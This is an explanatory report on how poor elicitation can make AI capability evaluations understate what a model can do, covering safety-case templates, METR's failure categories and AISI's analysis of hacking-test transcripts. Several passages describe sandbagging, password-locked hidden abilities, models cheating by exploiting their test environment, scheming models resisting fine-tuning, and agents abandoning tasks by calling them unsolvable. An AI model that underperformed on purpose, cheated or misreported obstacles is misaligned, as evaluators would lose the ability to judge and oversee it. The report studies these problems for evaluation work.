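# Poor elicitation as an explanation for low AI capability scores

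## What a capability test measures and why a low score is ambiguous

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. An evaluator picks an ability, such as finding security holes in software, collects tasks that require it, runs the model on them and scores the results. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and so do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). When the ability is dangerous, a low score is reassuring, because a model that cannot break into a network will not do so for anyone, even if every safeguard around it fails.

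A low score is also hard to interpret because the model may lack the ability or the test may have failed to bring it out. *Elicitation* is evaluators' term for getting a model to show what it can do. A test *under-elicits* when the model could score higher with feasible further elicitation effort.

Regulation now relies on this kind of evidence. *Declare and Justify* (2024) lists adequate elicitation among the core assumptions behind evaluations, and argues that developers cannot yet justify many of those assumptions well. Georgetown University's policy centre CSET describes the European Union's Code of Practice for makers of general-purpose AI as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*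 (2025) checked eight developers against that requirement. It lists methods that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported for their models, and finds none mentioned by Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Those five may have done the work without publishing it, but outsiders still cannot tell what a low score from them means.

Concern about poor elicitation arose because people had drawn latent abilities out of models, sometimes long after release. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) cites numerous cases. The evaluation group METR (2024) published early guidelines for finding such abilities during testing, and described its recommendations as reasoned guesses.

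### The parts of a test

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, pieces that are often shorter than a word. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives the example of "strawberry", which may reach the model as "str", "aw" and "berry". The *prompt* is the text the model receives. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, distinguish the prompt from the underlying problem. The problem might be the pair of numbers 23 and 34, and the prompt "What is 23 + 34?" Many prompts can express the same problem, and the choice of prompt can change the result a good deal.

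A *tool* is a program that the model can call, such as a Python interpreter. A *scaffold* is the program around the model that lets it act in steps, use tools and manage its memory. A simple scaffold repeatedly passes the model's command to a computer, returns the output and asks for the next command. People usually call a model inside such a loop an *agent*. *Inference compute* is the computation a model uses while working on a task, usually counted in tokens. A *token budget* is the evaluator's limit on those tokens, such as 2.5 million per attempt. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small set of examples, such as a few hundred worked solutions in the format the test requires.

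Scores come in several forms. A *pass rate* is the share of attempts that succeed. AISI reported in 2025 that models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023. A *time horizon* is the length of the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a person. A model with an 80% time horizon of 40 minutes succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person 40 minutes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports roughly that time horizon for one recent model on cybersecurity tasks, and a much longer one for the same model with a larger token budget.

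### Why a pass carries more weight than a failure

Harding and Sharadin write down what they take to be the working idea of ability among people who build and test models. Call the model *M*, the task *X*, and the set-up *B*, meaning the prompt, the tools, the settings and everything else around the model. Then:

*M* can do *X* if and only if there is some set-up *B* in which *M* reliably does *X*.

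A model can do a task if it succeeds in at least one set-up, so an evaluator needs only one success to show that it can, but has to rule out every set-up to show that it can't. Ten candidate prompts, five sets of tools, four token budgets and three fine-tuned versions make 600 combinations, and a typical test covers one or a handful. A single failure therefore proves only that the model failed in the set-up tested. Failures in well-chosen set-ups are still some evidence that the model would fail in others, because set-ups resemble one another.

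Cognitive scientists have long made a similar distinction between *competence* and *performance*. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A nervous student can fail an exam despite having the competence to pass, and a student who cheats can pass without it. Millière and Rathkopf object that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost entirely in one direction, questioning whether a success shows competence but accepting a failure as evidence that the model lacks it.

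A passing score can also mislead. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that neither one success nor one failure settles whether a model has a capacity. That is right for broad capacities such as skill at arithmetic, but for a single task, a genuine pass is stronger evidence than a failure. Not every pass is genuine. Harding and Sharadin imagine a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct but is no evidence that the model can add. A model may also have memorised the solution or got lucky. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, where a model appears to complete a hard task by exploiting the task or its environment. Evaluators therefore need to check how a model achieved a surprising pass. How often the model must succeed depends on the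 stakes, and Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful outputs, one occurrence may be enough to worry about.

Even so, a critic cannot dismiss every failure as poor elicitation. *Deflating Deflationism* treats this as a case of inference to the best explanation. After a failure, we can still credit a system with an ability if some plausible explanation of the failure is better than the explanation that the system lacks the ability. A specific fault that someone can fix before retesting the system can meet that standard, but the claim that better elicitation might have worked is too vague.

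### Three senses of "capable"

People who disagree about a low score are often making different claims. "This model cannot write a working exploit" may mean that the model as shipped, with its usual instructions and refusals, does not write one. It may mean that the model would still fail with feasible help, such as better prompts, more tools, a larger budget and light fine-tuning. Or it may mean the model could not learn to do it even with substantial further training. Each claim is stronger than the one before, and a test run on default settings supports only the first.

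Which sense matters depends on who will get hold of the model. A firm choosing software to process its invoices can reasonably test the product as shipped. For dangerous capabilities, METR argues for a wider view. Anyone who steals a model or downloads an openly released one can fine-tune it. Even if the developer keeps the model secure, many people will try many approaches on it, and it is hard to set an upper limit on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve.

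*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes *latent* capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from *absent* ones, which the model can acquire only through explicit training. (Steering means adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs.) Fine-tuning is hard to classify under this distinction because a little may only stop a model from refusing or teach it the answer format, while a lot may teach the skill itself.

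The same paper counts a capability as present when the model's average score, across a range of questions and prompts, stays significantly above a baseline. This differs from the "some set-up" formula. Suppose a model solves 90% of problems with one prompt and none with nine others. Its average is 9%, which might well count as lacking the capability, but anyone who knows the right prompt can get a 90% success rate. For questions of misuse, the 90% figure is the relevant one, since an attacker can choose the prompt. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that evaluators have to state what a higher score is supposed to mean, because different theories of capability measure different things. *Frontier Lag* (2026) calls a capability claim that omits the elicitation behind it "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

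### Four ways to under-elicit

A weak prompt can cause a low score. One group of researchers found that people beat language models at matching subjects to verbs across deeply nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the task. Millière and Rathkopf recount that when Andrew Lampinen added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

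A model may score low on a test because it lacks tools or scaffolding. Models do well on letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but do worse when the puzzle uses a scrambled alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took the drop as a sign that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a Python interpreter. If they are right, the models scored low because they lacked that tool.

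A model can score low because it was given too little compute at inference. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that refines its internal state over many rounds before it answers. In one fill-in-the-blank question, someone storing glow sticks in jars had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few rounds the model favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks", with no change to the model or the question. Compute also matters on longer tasks. No model that AISI tested could finish one simulated cyberattack, about 20 hours' work for an expert, on a budget below 30 million tokens.

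Hofstätter and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless a password appeared, then tried to recover it by other means. On a code-writing task, they found that only fine-tuning could bring out what their new type of model concealed. A test without fine-tuning can therefore miss an ability completely. Because the researchers created the concealment on purpose, the result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary models.

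These causes can overlap. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a scaffold that has a coding agent stop and report its difficulties. Scores rose, but the agent also used more tokens than the plain version in every comparison on two sets of puzzles. The extra compute plausibly explains part of the gain, and the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the scaffold's structure.

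### Sandbagging, chance and badly chosen tasks

*Sandbagging* is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Under-elicitation is a shortfall in the tester's effort that more of the usual effort should fix, whereas a sandbagging model may keep failing even with perfect tools and an enormous budget. Open refusal is a different and easier problem because the evaluator can see it in the record of the run.

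Chance affects scores because models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If each attempt is independent, a model that passes 30% of the time will fail three times in a row in about 34% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis. Repeating a test reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct under-elicitation. If the model's tool is broken, a hundred attempts will only measure more precisely how well it performs with that broken tool.

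A badly chosen task measures the wrong thing however well the evaluator runs it. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a man who claims to recognise forged Ming vases but whose examiners show him only vases from another dynasty. Language tests have the same problem. Hu and Frank tested models' grammar in two ways. They asked the models which of two sentences was better, and they checked whether the models assigned a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied". The models often did better on the probability check. The explicit question also tested whether a model can judge sentences, which is a separate skill from tracking grammar.

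### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent can repair a fault in a medium-sized program. The agent has one tool, which runs a command and returns only the first 4,000 characters of output. The program's own checks print 9,000 characters, with the error message at the end. In ten attempts, the agent edits ten plausible files, all of them wrong, and never passes.

The evaluator reads the runs, notices that every output breaks off mid-line, and changes the tool to return the last 4,000 characters instead. The agent now passes seven times out of ten with the same model, prompt and token budget. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the measured score and the score reachable with a stated amount of further effort. Here the gap was 70 percentage points, and the effort was one small correction to the tool.

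Ordinary statistics would not have caught this fault. Zero passes in ten independent attempts give a 95% upper limit of about 26% on the pass rate, far below what the agent achieved an hour later with the repaired tool. The calculation accounts for chance within one set-up, but not for differences between set-ups. Such a fault is plausible, since METR's list of easily fixed failures includes agent code that accidentally cuts off the task instructions. If the agent had still scored zero with the repaired tool, the evaluator would have ruled out one explanation but would still have needed to check the prompt, the budget and fine-tuning.

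## Stating the inability claim and the effort it requires

No test can support a claim as loose as "this model cannot carry out cyberattacks." Under Harding and Sharadin's formula, "cannot" covers every set-up anyone might ever try. "Cyberattacks" is also vague, because it includes both defacing a school's website and shutting down a power grid, and a model that fails at the second may well manage the first.

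An evaluator can make the claim testable by limiting it to the set-ups that a particular kind of attacker could build before a particular date. Call the attacker *A*, the date *T* and the lowest worrying score *θ*. The claim is then:

For every set-up *B* that *A* could build by *T*, model *M* scores below *θ* on task *X*.

Nobody can test all of these set-ups either, but the attacker's access, money, skill and time now limit which ones count. Someone who doubts the claim can point to a set-up that this attacker could build but the evaluator never tried.

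### Writing a claim that a test can check

An invented example of a testable claim might read:

> Until 30 June 2027, data analysts with no security training who have $1,000, six weeks and this model with its refusals removed will find a smaller share of the flaws in these 50 programs than junior security staff find without the model.

Most of the elements of an inability claim come from *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which builds its claims from a threat actor, a way of causing harm and a target. Its main example is a "technical non-expert" who uses a model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply. Goemans and colleagues want to show that the model cannot give this person *uplift*, their term for raising someone's performance to the level of a more skilled attacker.

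This is an *inability argument*, an argument that the system is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing even without safeguards. The claim therefore needs the words "with its refusals removed". If the analysts had failed because the model refused to help, the test would have measured a safeguard.

The threshold needs a baseline. Suppose junior security staff with only a search engine find 40% of the flaws, and analysts without the model find 10%. If analysts with the model find 25%, the claim holds, although the model has more than doubled their result. If they find 45%, the claim is false. Good baselines are hard to get, as Goemans and colleagues concede, because volunteers in a study lack a real attacker's motives and constraints. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for developers, avoids the comparison with aided attackers. In its August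 version, the cyber threshold is a model that solves, with 50% reliability, challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. An evaluator can measure that without recruiting new analysts for every model, but learns less about whom the model would help.

An attacker's access to a model determines which methods they can use. Someone who uses it through the developer's servers can fine-tune it only if the developer offers that service, while someone who has downloaded its *weights*, the numbers that training produced, can fine-tune it without permission. Nobody can effectively withdraw a downloaded model, so an inability claim about one has to hold for longer.

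The date turns the claim into a prediction. A test in December shows how the model performs with December's methods, but the claim also covers scaffolds published in the spring. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a claim that includes a buffer for one year of expected improvements in scaffolding and prompting. Once improvements use up the buffer, the developer must write a new safety case. In the invented example, an evaluator who expects better methods to add up to ten percentage points by June could accept a measured score of 25%, but not 32%, against the 40% threshold.

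### An argument from missing evidence

A low score supports an inability claim through a short argument:

1. If the model had the capability, this test would probably have given a high score.
2. The test gave a low score.
3. So the model probably lacks the capability.

Philosophers call this an argument from ignorance, and textbooks often list it as a fallacy. Douglas Walton, in *Arguments from Ignorance* (1996), argued that it is often reasonable. In his version, we conclude that a statement is false because we would know if it were true, and we don't. Whether that works depends on how thorough the search was. A traveller who sees no flight to Oslo on the departures board can conclude that none is leaving soon only after reading the whole board.

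On Walton's account, it also matters who carries the burden of proof. The developer carries it in a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a given use. Buhl and colleagues describe the starting assumption as that the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. So if the search was too thin, the developer can't treat the question as open and proceed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* reports that the company has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had.

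Under-elicitation undermines the first premise. The second can still be true: the evaluator ran the test, graded it correctly and got a low score. But a capable model would also have scored low with a broken tool, like the one that cut off the error messages. Badly chosen tasks also undermine the first premise, while a grading mistake undermines the second.

A critic who refutes the first premise removes the argument's support but does not show that the model has the capability. The evaluator then knows no more about the capability than before the test. The strength of the support from a sound test depends on its *detection rate*, the probability that the model would score high if it had the capability.

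### The elicitation claims in the cyber template

Goemans and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI, turn this reasoning into a diagram of numbered claims. They break each claim into narrower ones until evidence can support them directly. C marks a claim, E a piece of evidence and D a *defeater*, a reason why a claim might fail despite the evidence for it. An "x" marks a claim that a step in the argument is sound, for instance because the narrower claims leave nothing out.

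Before the elicitation step in the diagram, the developer argues that the tasks are good stand-ins for real attacks and chooses how to run them, such as by having people use the model through a chat window or having the model work as an agent. Claim C7.1 then states a particular result, such as a score no higher than a junior professional's on the flaw-finding tasks. Independent reviews and repeat analyses (E7.1) guard against errors in running the test or reading the results.

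C7.x adds that there was no under-elicitation. This is the part of the first premise that concerns effort. Goemans and colleagues say the evaluator has to bring out the model's capabilities only as fully as the risk model requires. For a claim about an analyst with $1,000, the evaluator does not have to try everything that a government laboratory could.

They divide C7.x into two claims, one for each way it could fail. C8.1 is the claim that there is no *prosaic under-elicitation*, which they define as effort that falls short of the "reasonably foreseeable elicitation capabilities" of the relevant attacker. (Their text once misprints C8.1 as C7.1.) C8.2 is the claim that there is no sandbagging.

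Three kinds of evidence support these claims. E8.1 consists of adherence to outside elicitation guidelines, such as METR's, and audits of the developer's internal quality management. This evidence is indirect, because a team can follow a sensible procedure, pass the audit and still overlook a broken tool. Goemans and colleagues also want independent reviewers to read a written account of the elicitation work and transcripts of individual runs. Transcripts are much better evidence here, because a reviewer can see in them that a tool was broken.

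E8.2 is evidence that the evaluator keeps up with the best public methods, for instance by watching the leaderboards where people post agents' scores on shared tests. If a public agent solves 60% of a set of hacking exercises and the evaluator's agent, running the same model, solves 35%, the evaluator knows that better elicitation exists. Defeater D8.1 is that public information about methods is always incomplete, since some people, such as criminal groups, have reasons to keep their improvements secret.

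E8.3 is fine-tuning on worked examples of the task, and it supports both C8.1 and C8.2. Defeater D8.2 covers ways the fine-tuning might fall short. A state might have a private database of software flaws and train on better examples than the evaluator has. The evaluator's examples might also demonstrate a method the model cannot learn, when it could have succeeded with a different method.

D8.3 concerns a model that resists the training itself. Goemans and colleagues argue that a scheming model could evade fine-tuning only after a sudden, large jump in capability. They suggest that tracking performance growth across a family of models could provide some evidence against such a jump.

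They offer the same remedy, a more cautious threshold, for D8.1 and for an attacker with better training data. In the invented example, the evaluator might lower the threshold from 40% to 30%, so that an attacker whose secret scaffold adds ten points would still not reach the level of junior security staff. This works only if someone can estimate how much the scaffold adds, which nobody can do well because it is secret.

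Goemans and colleagues' 2024 treatment of sandbagging is dated. They thought it very unlikely that models at the time could sandbag, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* now includes a model that "may subtly underperform when instructed" among its examples for the lowest level of loss-of-control risk. Goemans and colleagues also consider sandbagging less relevant to a case that covers only misuse. That would be right if the model hid its ability from attackers as well as testers, but a model that underperforms only when it recognises a test could still fully help an attacker.

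C8.x is the claim that prosaic under-elicitation and sandbagging are the only key sources of under-elicitation. Goemans and colleagues assume this without evidence, and their own definitions leave room for doubt. For example, someone might publish a technique three months after the test that nobody could reasonably have foreseen and that doubles the model's score. Neither category would cover this case, because the evaluator's effort did not fall short of what was foreseeable and the model did not underperform on purpose. The password-locked models of Hofstätter and colleagues are also hard to classify, since a model whose trainers hid an ability need not have a strategic reason to underperform. A developer who uses the template should therefore support C8.x, for example by adding a margin for later techniques and checking where the training data came from.

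### Matching the effort to the attacker

Goemans and colleagues' rule is that the required effort grows with the attacker's sophistication. For an unsophisticated attacker, limited elicitation may be enough. For a sophisticated one, the evaluator needs a more thorough process, and the most demanding standard is state-of-the-art elicitation, with repeated rounds of improving the prompts, tools, scaffold and fine-tuning. (When to end those rounds is a separate question.) Their definitions give each kind of attacker a budget:

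| Attacker | Background | Money | Time | AI resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-technical novice | No technical, coding or security expertise | Up to $1,000 | Several weeks | Commercial models and basic AI tools |
| Technical non-expert | Some technical skill, little or no security knowledge | Up to $1,000 | Several weeks | Commercial models and basic AI tools |
| Cybersecurity apprentice | 1–3 years in security, or similar skill | Up to $1,000 | Several weeks | Commercial models and basic AI tools |
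| Cybersecurity practitioner | 3–10 years in security, with a specialism | Up to $1,000 | Not given | Commercial models; can repurpose commercial AI tools for break-in testing |
| Moderately resourced state | Many specialists across the field | $1–10 million | Several months | Advanced tools, proprietary information, specialised scaffolds |
| Well-resourced state | Significant expertise across the field | $10 million–$1 billion | Years | Custom systems, fine-tuning on private data |

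They also name a cybersecurity expert, ranked between the practitioner and the states, without setting a budget.

Even the smallest budget in the table, the novice's $1,000, buys 100 million tokens at an assumed price of $10 per million. An evaluator who limits a test to 2.5 million tokens per attempt spends at most $25 on each, a fortieth of what the novice could spend on one. The minimum of 30 million tokens that AISI's simulated cyberattack required would cost $300, which every attacker in the table can afford. An evaluator who believes that novices call for little effort can thus under-elicit even for a novice.

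Skill is harder to match because novices can use what experts publish. A novice who cannot write a good scaffold can download one. The effort appropriate to a novice therefore includes whatever skilled people have put online, and it rises over time even if the novice's own skill doesn't. Goemans and colleagues' phrase "reasonably foreseeable" can cover this, but an evaluator who pictures a lone beginner typing into a chat window will miss it.

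Evaluators cannot meet the rule's requirement at the top of the table, because no testing team will spend hundreds of millions of dollars over several years eliciting one dangerous ability from one model. Goemans and colleagues try to reduce the problem by starting with the "easiest" risks, those that need the least sophisticated capabilities. They argue that if a model cannot help with these, it is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere.

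A model that fails to help one user may still help another who puts more effort into elicitation. Suppose a model fails to help an analyst who has $1,000 and a downloaded scaffold. A state could fine-tune the same model on private data and get much more from it, so the analyst's failure is weak evidence that the state would fail too. The evaluator can limit the inability claim to the analyst, or do more elicitation before extending it to the state.

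### What codes and company policies require

The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to use state-of-the-art elicitation even when the attacker is weak. METR based its sample policy mainly on the code, and the policy calls for state-of-the-art techniques "to avoid underestimating model capabilities". In its notes, METR explains that "state of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. A developer could match the elicitation of the analyst with $1,000 and still fall short of that standard.

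Company policies tend to state the aim of testing more readily than the amount of effort it requires. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists, as one of those elements, an intention to test in a way that "does not underestimate the full capabilities of the model". An outsider cannot use that intention to check whether a developer put in enough effort.

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, contained specific figures, including 1% of compute for elicitation. In October 2024 the company replaced these with a general requirement to match the efforts expected of potential adversaries, reasoning that specific methods can become outdated. By May 2025, the policy had an "Elicitation" clause that required researchers to show that they could not get sufficiently useful results from the model "when given enough resources to extrapolate to realistic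 attackers". They had to test versions without safety training and consider the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting that such attackers could use. At minimum, they had to fine-tune the model in basic ways to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. If Anthropic couldn't make the required case, it would act as though the model had passed the threshold.

The same policy could require a full new assessment of a model after six months of accumulated progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods, even if the model had not changed.

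Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version that took effect on July 8, 2026, has no such clause in its main text. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic instead promises to make a "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, and to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It says AI is developing too fast to specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Any outside reviewers it uses must know how evaluations can mislead.

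This may produce better judgements than a fixed rule would, but it gives a reader less to check a low score against. Such checks are useful because some early evaluations lacked basic techniques such as having the model reason step by step, as Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on the page that records the policy's history. Besides the scaling policy, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet legal requirements, with its own tiers for assessing capabilities.

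OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explicitly ties the effort to the attacker. Evaluations should approximate "the full capability that the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract". Testers use the most capable system settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds. They should also fine-tune the model if OpenAI intends to release its weights. In practice this comes close to the state-of-the-art standard, because the best available scaffold is the same whoever the attacker is.

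In both of its frameworks, OpenAI also treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in real use. A lower bound alone cannot support an inability claim. If a model can score at least 25%, it might still be able to score 90%. Concluding that it is below a 40% threshold also requires an upper limit on what further elicitation could achieve. The *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for "appropriate safety margins" here but does not specify their size, so a reader needs the margin as well as the score to understand why OpenAI judged a model to be below a threshold.

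In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* after its model Astra came close to the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model meets that threshold under the framework. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI can therefore no longer argue that Astra is safe in cybersecurity on the grounds that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, and has to rely on safeguards.

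## Reading failed runs to separate fixable faults from real limits

The easiest way to find out what went wrong after a low score is to read the *transcripts*, which are full records of each run, including the instructions, everything the model wrote, and every tool call and its output. Transcripts can help distinguish a model that misunderstood the cryptography from one that kept calling a program nobody had installed, even if both had a pass rate of 20%.

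### Choosing what to read

METR's guidelines ask the evaluator to read every test run that fell short of the best possible score and write down why the agent failed. That is feasible for 40 runs but not for thousands, some longer than 10,000 words. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests sampling runs that hit tool errors or the token limit, tasks that the same model sometimes passes and sometimes fails, and cases where a model solved a hard task but failed an easier one. The sample should also include passes, because a behavior that is as common in passes as in failures probably doesn't explain the failures.

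Software can search the remaining transcripts, but keyword searches miss a lot. Dubois and colleagues searched the transcripts of a hacking test for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and found that models often refused without using these words. They then had a language model sort each run into one of four grades of refusal, and its labels matched a researcher's 99% of the time. While checking those labels, they noticed that some models had abandoned the task, claiming that it was unsolvable or that the test environment had problems, so they widened their definition of indirect refusal to include such cases.

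Sometimes the model is right that a task is unsolvable. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined the 50 airline tasks in τ-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, and found faults in 25. In some, the answer key required a cancellation that the airline's written policy forbade. Across 13 agents, the average share of tasks solved five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when the faulty tasks were removed. Kirgis and colleagues describe this as under-elicitation, but 20.8% of 50 tasks and 40% of 25 tasks are both about ten, so the agents solved no more tasks than before. Removing the faulty tasks made the score fairer but did not show how the agents would have done on repaired versions.

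### METR's three kinds of failure

METR's guidelines, from March 2024, sort failures by how easily someone could fix them.

*Spurious failures* have little to do with the model's ability, and a small general fix removes them. For example, a model with a working browser may say it can't use the internet because it is a language model. An agent may submit its answer without checking it, despite having most of its token budget left. Bugs in the agent's code, the task or the testing infrastructure always count as spurious. The evaluator has to deal with every spurious failure, even on the final test. METR allows three options: fix the fault and rerun the task, patch the run and let it continue, or count the failure as a success.

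*Real failures* have no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether more effort would help. For example, the model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept or struggle to use information from earlier in the run. The evaluator tries in good faith to reduce these failures during development, then accepts any that remain on the final test. A real failure doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit, because METR includes failures that a better scaffold would prevent, as long as that scaffold would take a lot of work to build or find.

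*Tradeoffs* are failures with an easy fix that might cause problems on other tasks. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens. Telling it to check less would help on that task but might cause careless mistakes on others. Or a browser tool may misread a few websites, each of which needs its own code. The evaluator can either fix tradeoffs on the final test, as with spurious failures, or work on them during development and accept whatever failures remain.

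Whether a failure is a fixable fault or a real limit often depends on the pattern of mistakes. METR counts the failure as real if a model overestimates how many tokens its plans will use on some tasks and underestimates on others. If the model always guesses too low, one extra line in its prompt might be enough to fix the problem. Similarly, an evaluator can supply missing knowledge such as today's date in every prompt, but a hint that helps with only one task isn't a general fix.

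The hypothetical tool that returned only the first 4,000 characters of output is a borderline case. Returning the last 4,000 characters instead revealed the error messages, but an agent that prints a long file would then lose the beginning. METR lists shortened output that hides important information as a tradeoff. But if the evaluator can save the full output to a file that the agent can search, that fix works in nearly every case, so the failure was spurious.

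When METR published these categories, it had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them or run experiments to see whether the three kinds of failure form natural groups and whether they respond to fixes as it expected. METR suggests checking the whole procedure on a reference model whose abilities are already familiar. Evaluators could also try it on a password-locked model like those of Hofstätter and colleagues. If the procedure works well, the final score should be the same with and without the password.

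### Development tasks and test tasks

METR has the evaluator divide the tasks into a development set and a test set. On the development tasks, the evaluator reads failures, changes the prompt or scaffold, retrains the model and tries again until the guidelines' stopping condition is met. The evaluator keeps the test tasks out of this work and uses them for the final score.

Suppose an agent keeps overlooking a password in a settings file, and the evaluator adds "check the settings files first" to its prompt. If the evaluator retests the agent on the same tasks, a higher score could mean that it has become better at finding passwords in general or only on those tasks. The evaluator can find out which by testing it on unseen tasks.

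Too much tailoring can lower the test score. For example, an agent that always starts with the settings files wastes tokens when the password is somewhere else. METR treats a development score far above the test score as a warning sign, especially if the failures on the two sets look different, and recommends also trying a less tailored agent in that case. Fixing spurious faults at test time carries less of this risk, because installing a missing package reveals nothing about the answer to a particular task.

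A third party can check the evaluator's work from the transcripts of the final test. Every run that counts as a failure needs a summary of what happened and why. The reviewer looks for spurious failures that the evaluator missed and checks the history of the rest, such as whether a failure is new on the test tasks or the evaluator tried and failed to fix it during development. If excluding or rerunning runs makes the total score significantly lower, METR also treats that as evidence of gaming, because a developer who wants a low score might declare successful runs invalid.

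Competent reviewers will disagree about some failures. Kirgis and colleagues' list of faulty airline tasks matched a list compiled separately by an Amazon team on 41 of the 50 tasks. GPT-5, following a written five-step procedure, flagged 35 tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues agreed with 23. They were only deciding whether each task was faulty, and sorting failures into METR's three categories takes more judgement. A reviewer therefore needs the transcripts as well as the evaluator's counts.

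### What AISI found in 6,390 transcripts

In October 2025, UK AISI published an analysis of nine models' attempts at 71 hacking exercises. Each model tried each exercise ten times. In each attempt, the agent had to find and submit a hidden string, the *flag*, using at most 2.5 million tokens. The models came from two developers, which the institute calls A and B, and were released between February 2024 and May 2025.

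The researchers began by reading a sample of failed runs from ten tasks and noting anything that suggested a bug or under-elicitation. To measure how common these patterns were, they used software to count messages and tool calls in every run and to search for specific phrases. For a subset of runs, they also had GPT-4.1 read the agent's messages one at a time and mark statements such as "The task can't be solved with the information provided". This proved more reliable than giving GPT-4.1 a whole transcript.

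Refusals were the most serious problem. Model B4 did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. In those runs, 95% of its messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", usually entered into the tool for submitting flags. Across 710 attempts, it used that tool 60,000 times. For B5, a refusal phrase appeared in 10% of transcripts and a warning about the developer's usage policy in 31%. UK AISI's shorter summary, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, attributes the 10% and the policy warnings to two different agents and omits B4's 30%, so the full analysis is the better source for these figures.

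Malformed tool calls were rare, but some models often failed to call a tool. The instructions required a tool call in every turn, yet models B1, B2 and B3 made one in fewer than 75% of their messages. According to the shorter summary, two agents were below 50%. Developer A's reasoning models barely used their reasoning mode, although the researchers had set it to "high".

Those three B models also tended to give up. On ten tasks that they failed, they used between 20% and 60% of their messages to say that the task was unsolvable, ask for more information or tell the user what to do. The scaffold answered each message that lacked a tool call with an instruction to continue, so a run could reach its token limit long after the model had stopped working on the task. An evaluator who saw only the token count might conclude that the model needed a bigger budget.

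The researchers did not repair these faults and rerun the tests, so they could not say how much the scores would have risen. They concluded that B4's results could not show whether it could solve the tasks it hadn't attempted. The rates also varied too much between models to apply to a new one. The newest model from each of the two developers almost never gave up in the runs that GPT-4.1 checked, but one of them, B5, had refusals and policy warnings.

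### What each explanation predicts

Failures caused by under-elicitation should look different in the transcripts from failures caused by a real limit. The table combines METR's warning signs with what METR's definitions imply about fixes.

| What to check | Under-elicitation predicts | A real limit predicts | Mixed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors across runs | The same error recurs, in the same direction | Reasoning errors vary from run to run | One habit hurts some tasks and helps others |
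| Easy tasks | The agent fails many of them | The agent passes most, then fails more as tasks get harder | The agent fails easy tasks of one type only |
| Who can spot the error | An attentive person with no special knowledge of the task | Often only someone who knows the subject | The fault is obvious, but the right fix is not |
| Effect of a general fix | Runs succeed, including on new tasks | Reasoning errors remain | The agent gets further, then fails for another reason |

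No single row is enough to tell a fixable fault from a real limit. In the invented example with the shortened output, the agent edited ten different files in ten attempts. All ten errors came from the shortened output, but someone who read only the agent's actions would have seen varied reasoning errors and could have mistaken them for a real limit. The evaluator therefore has to read the tool outputs as closely as the model's replies.

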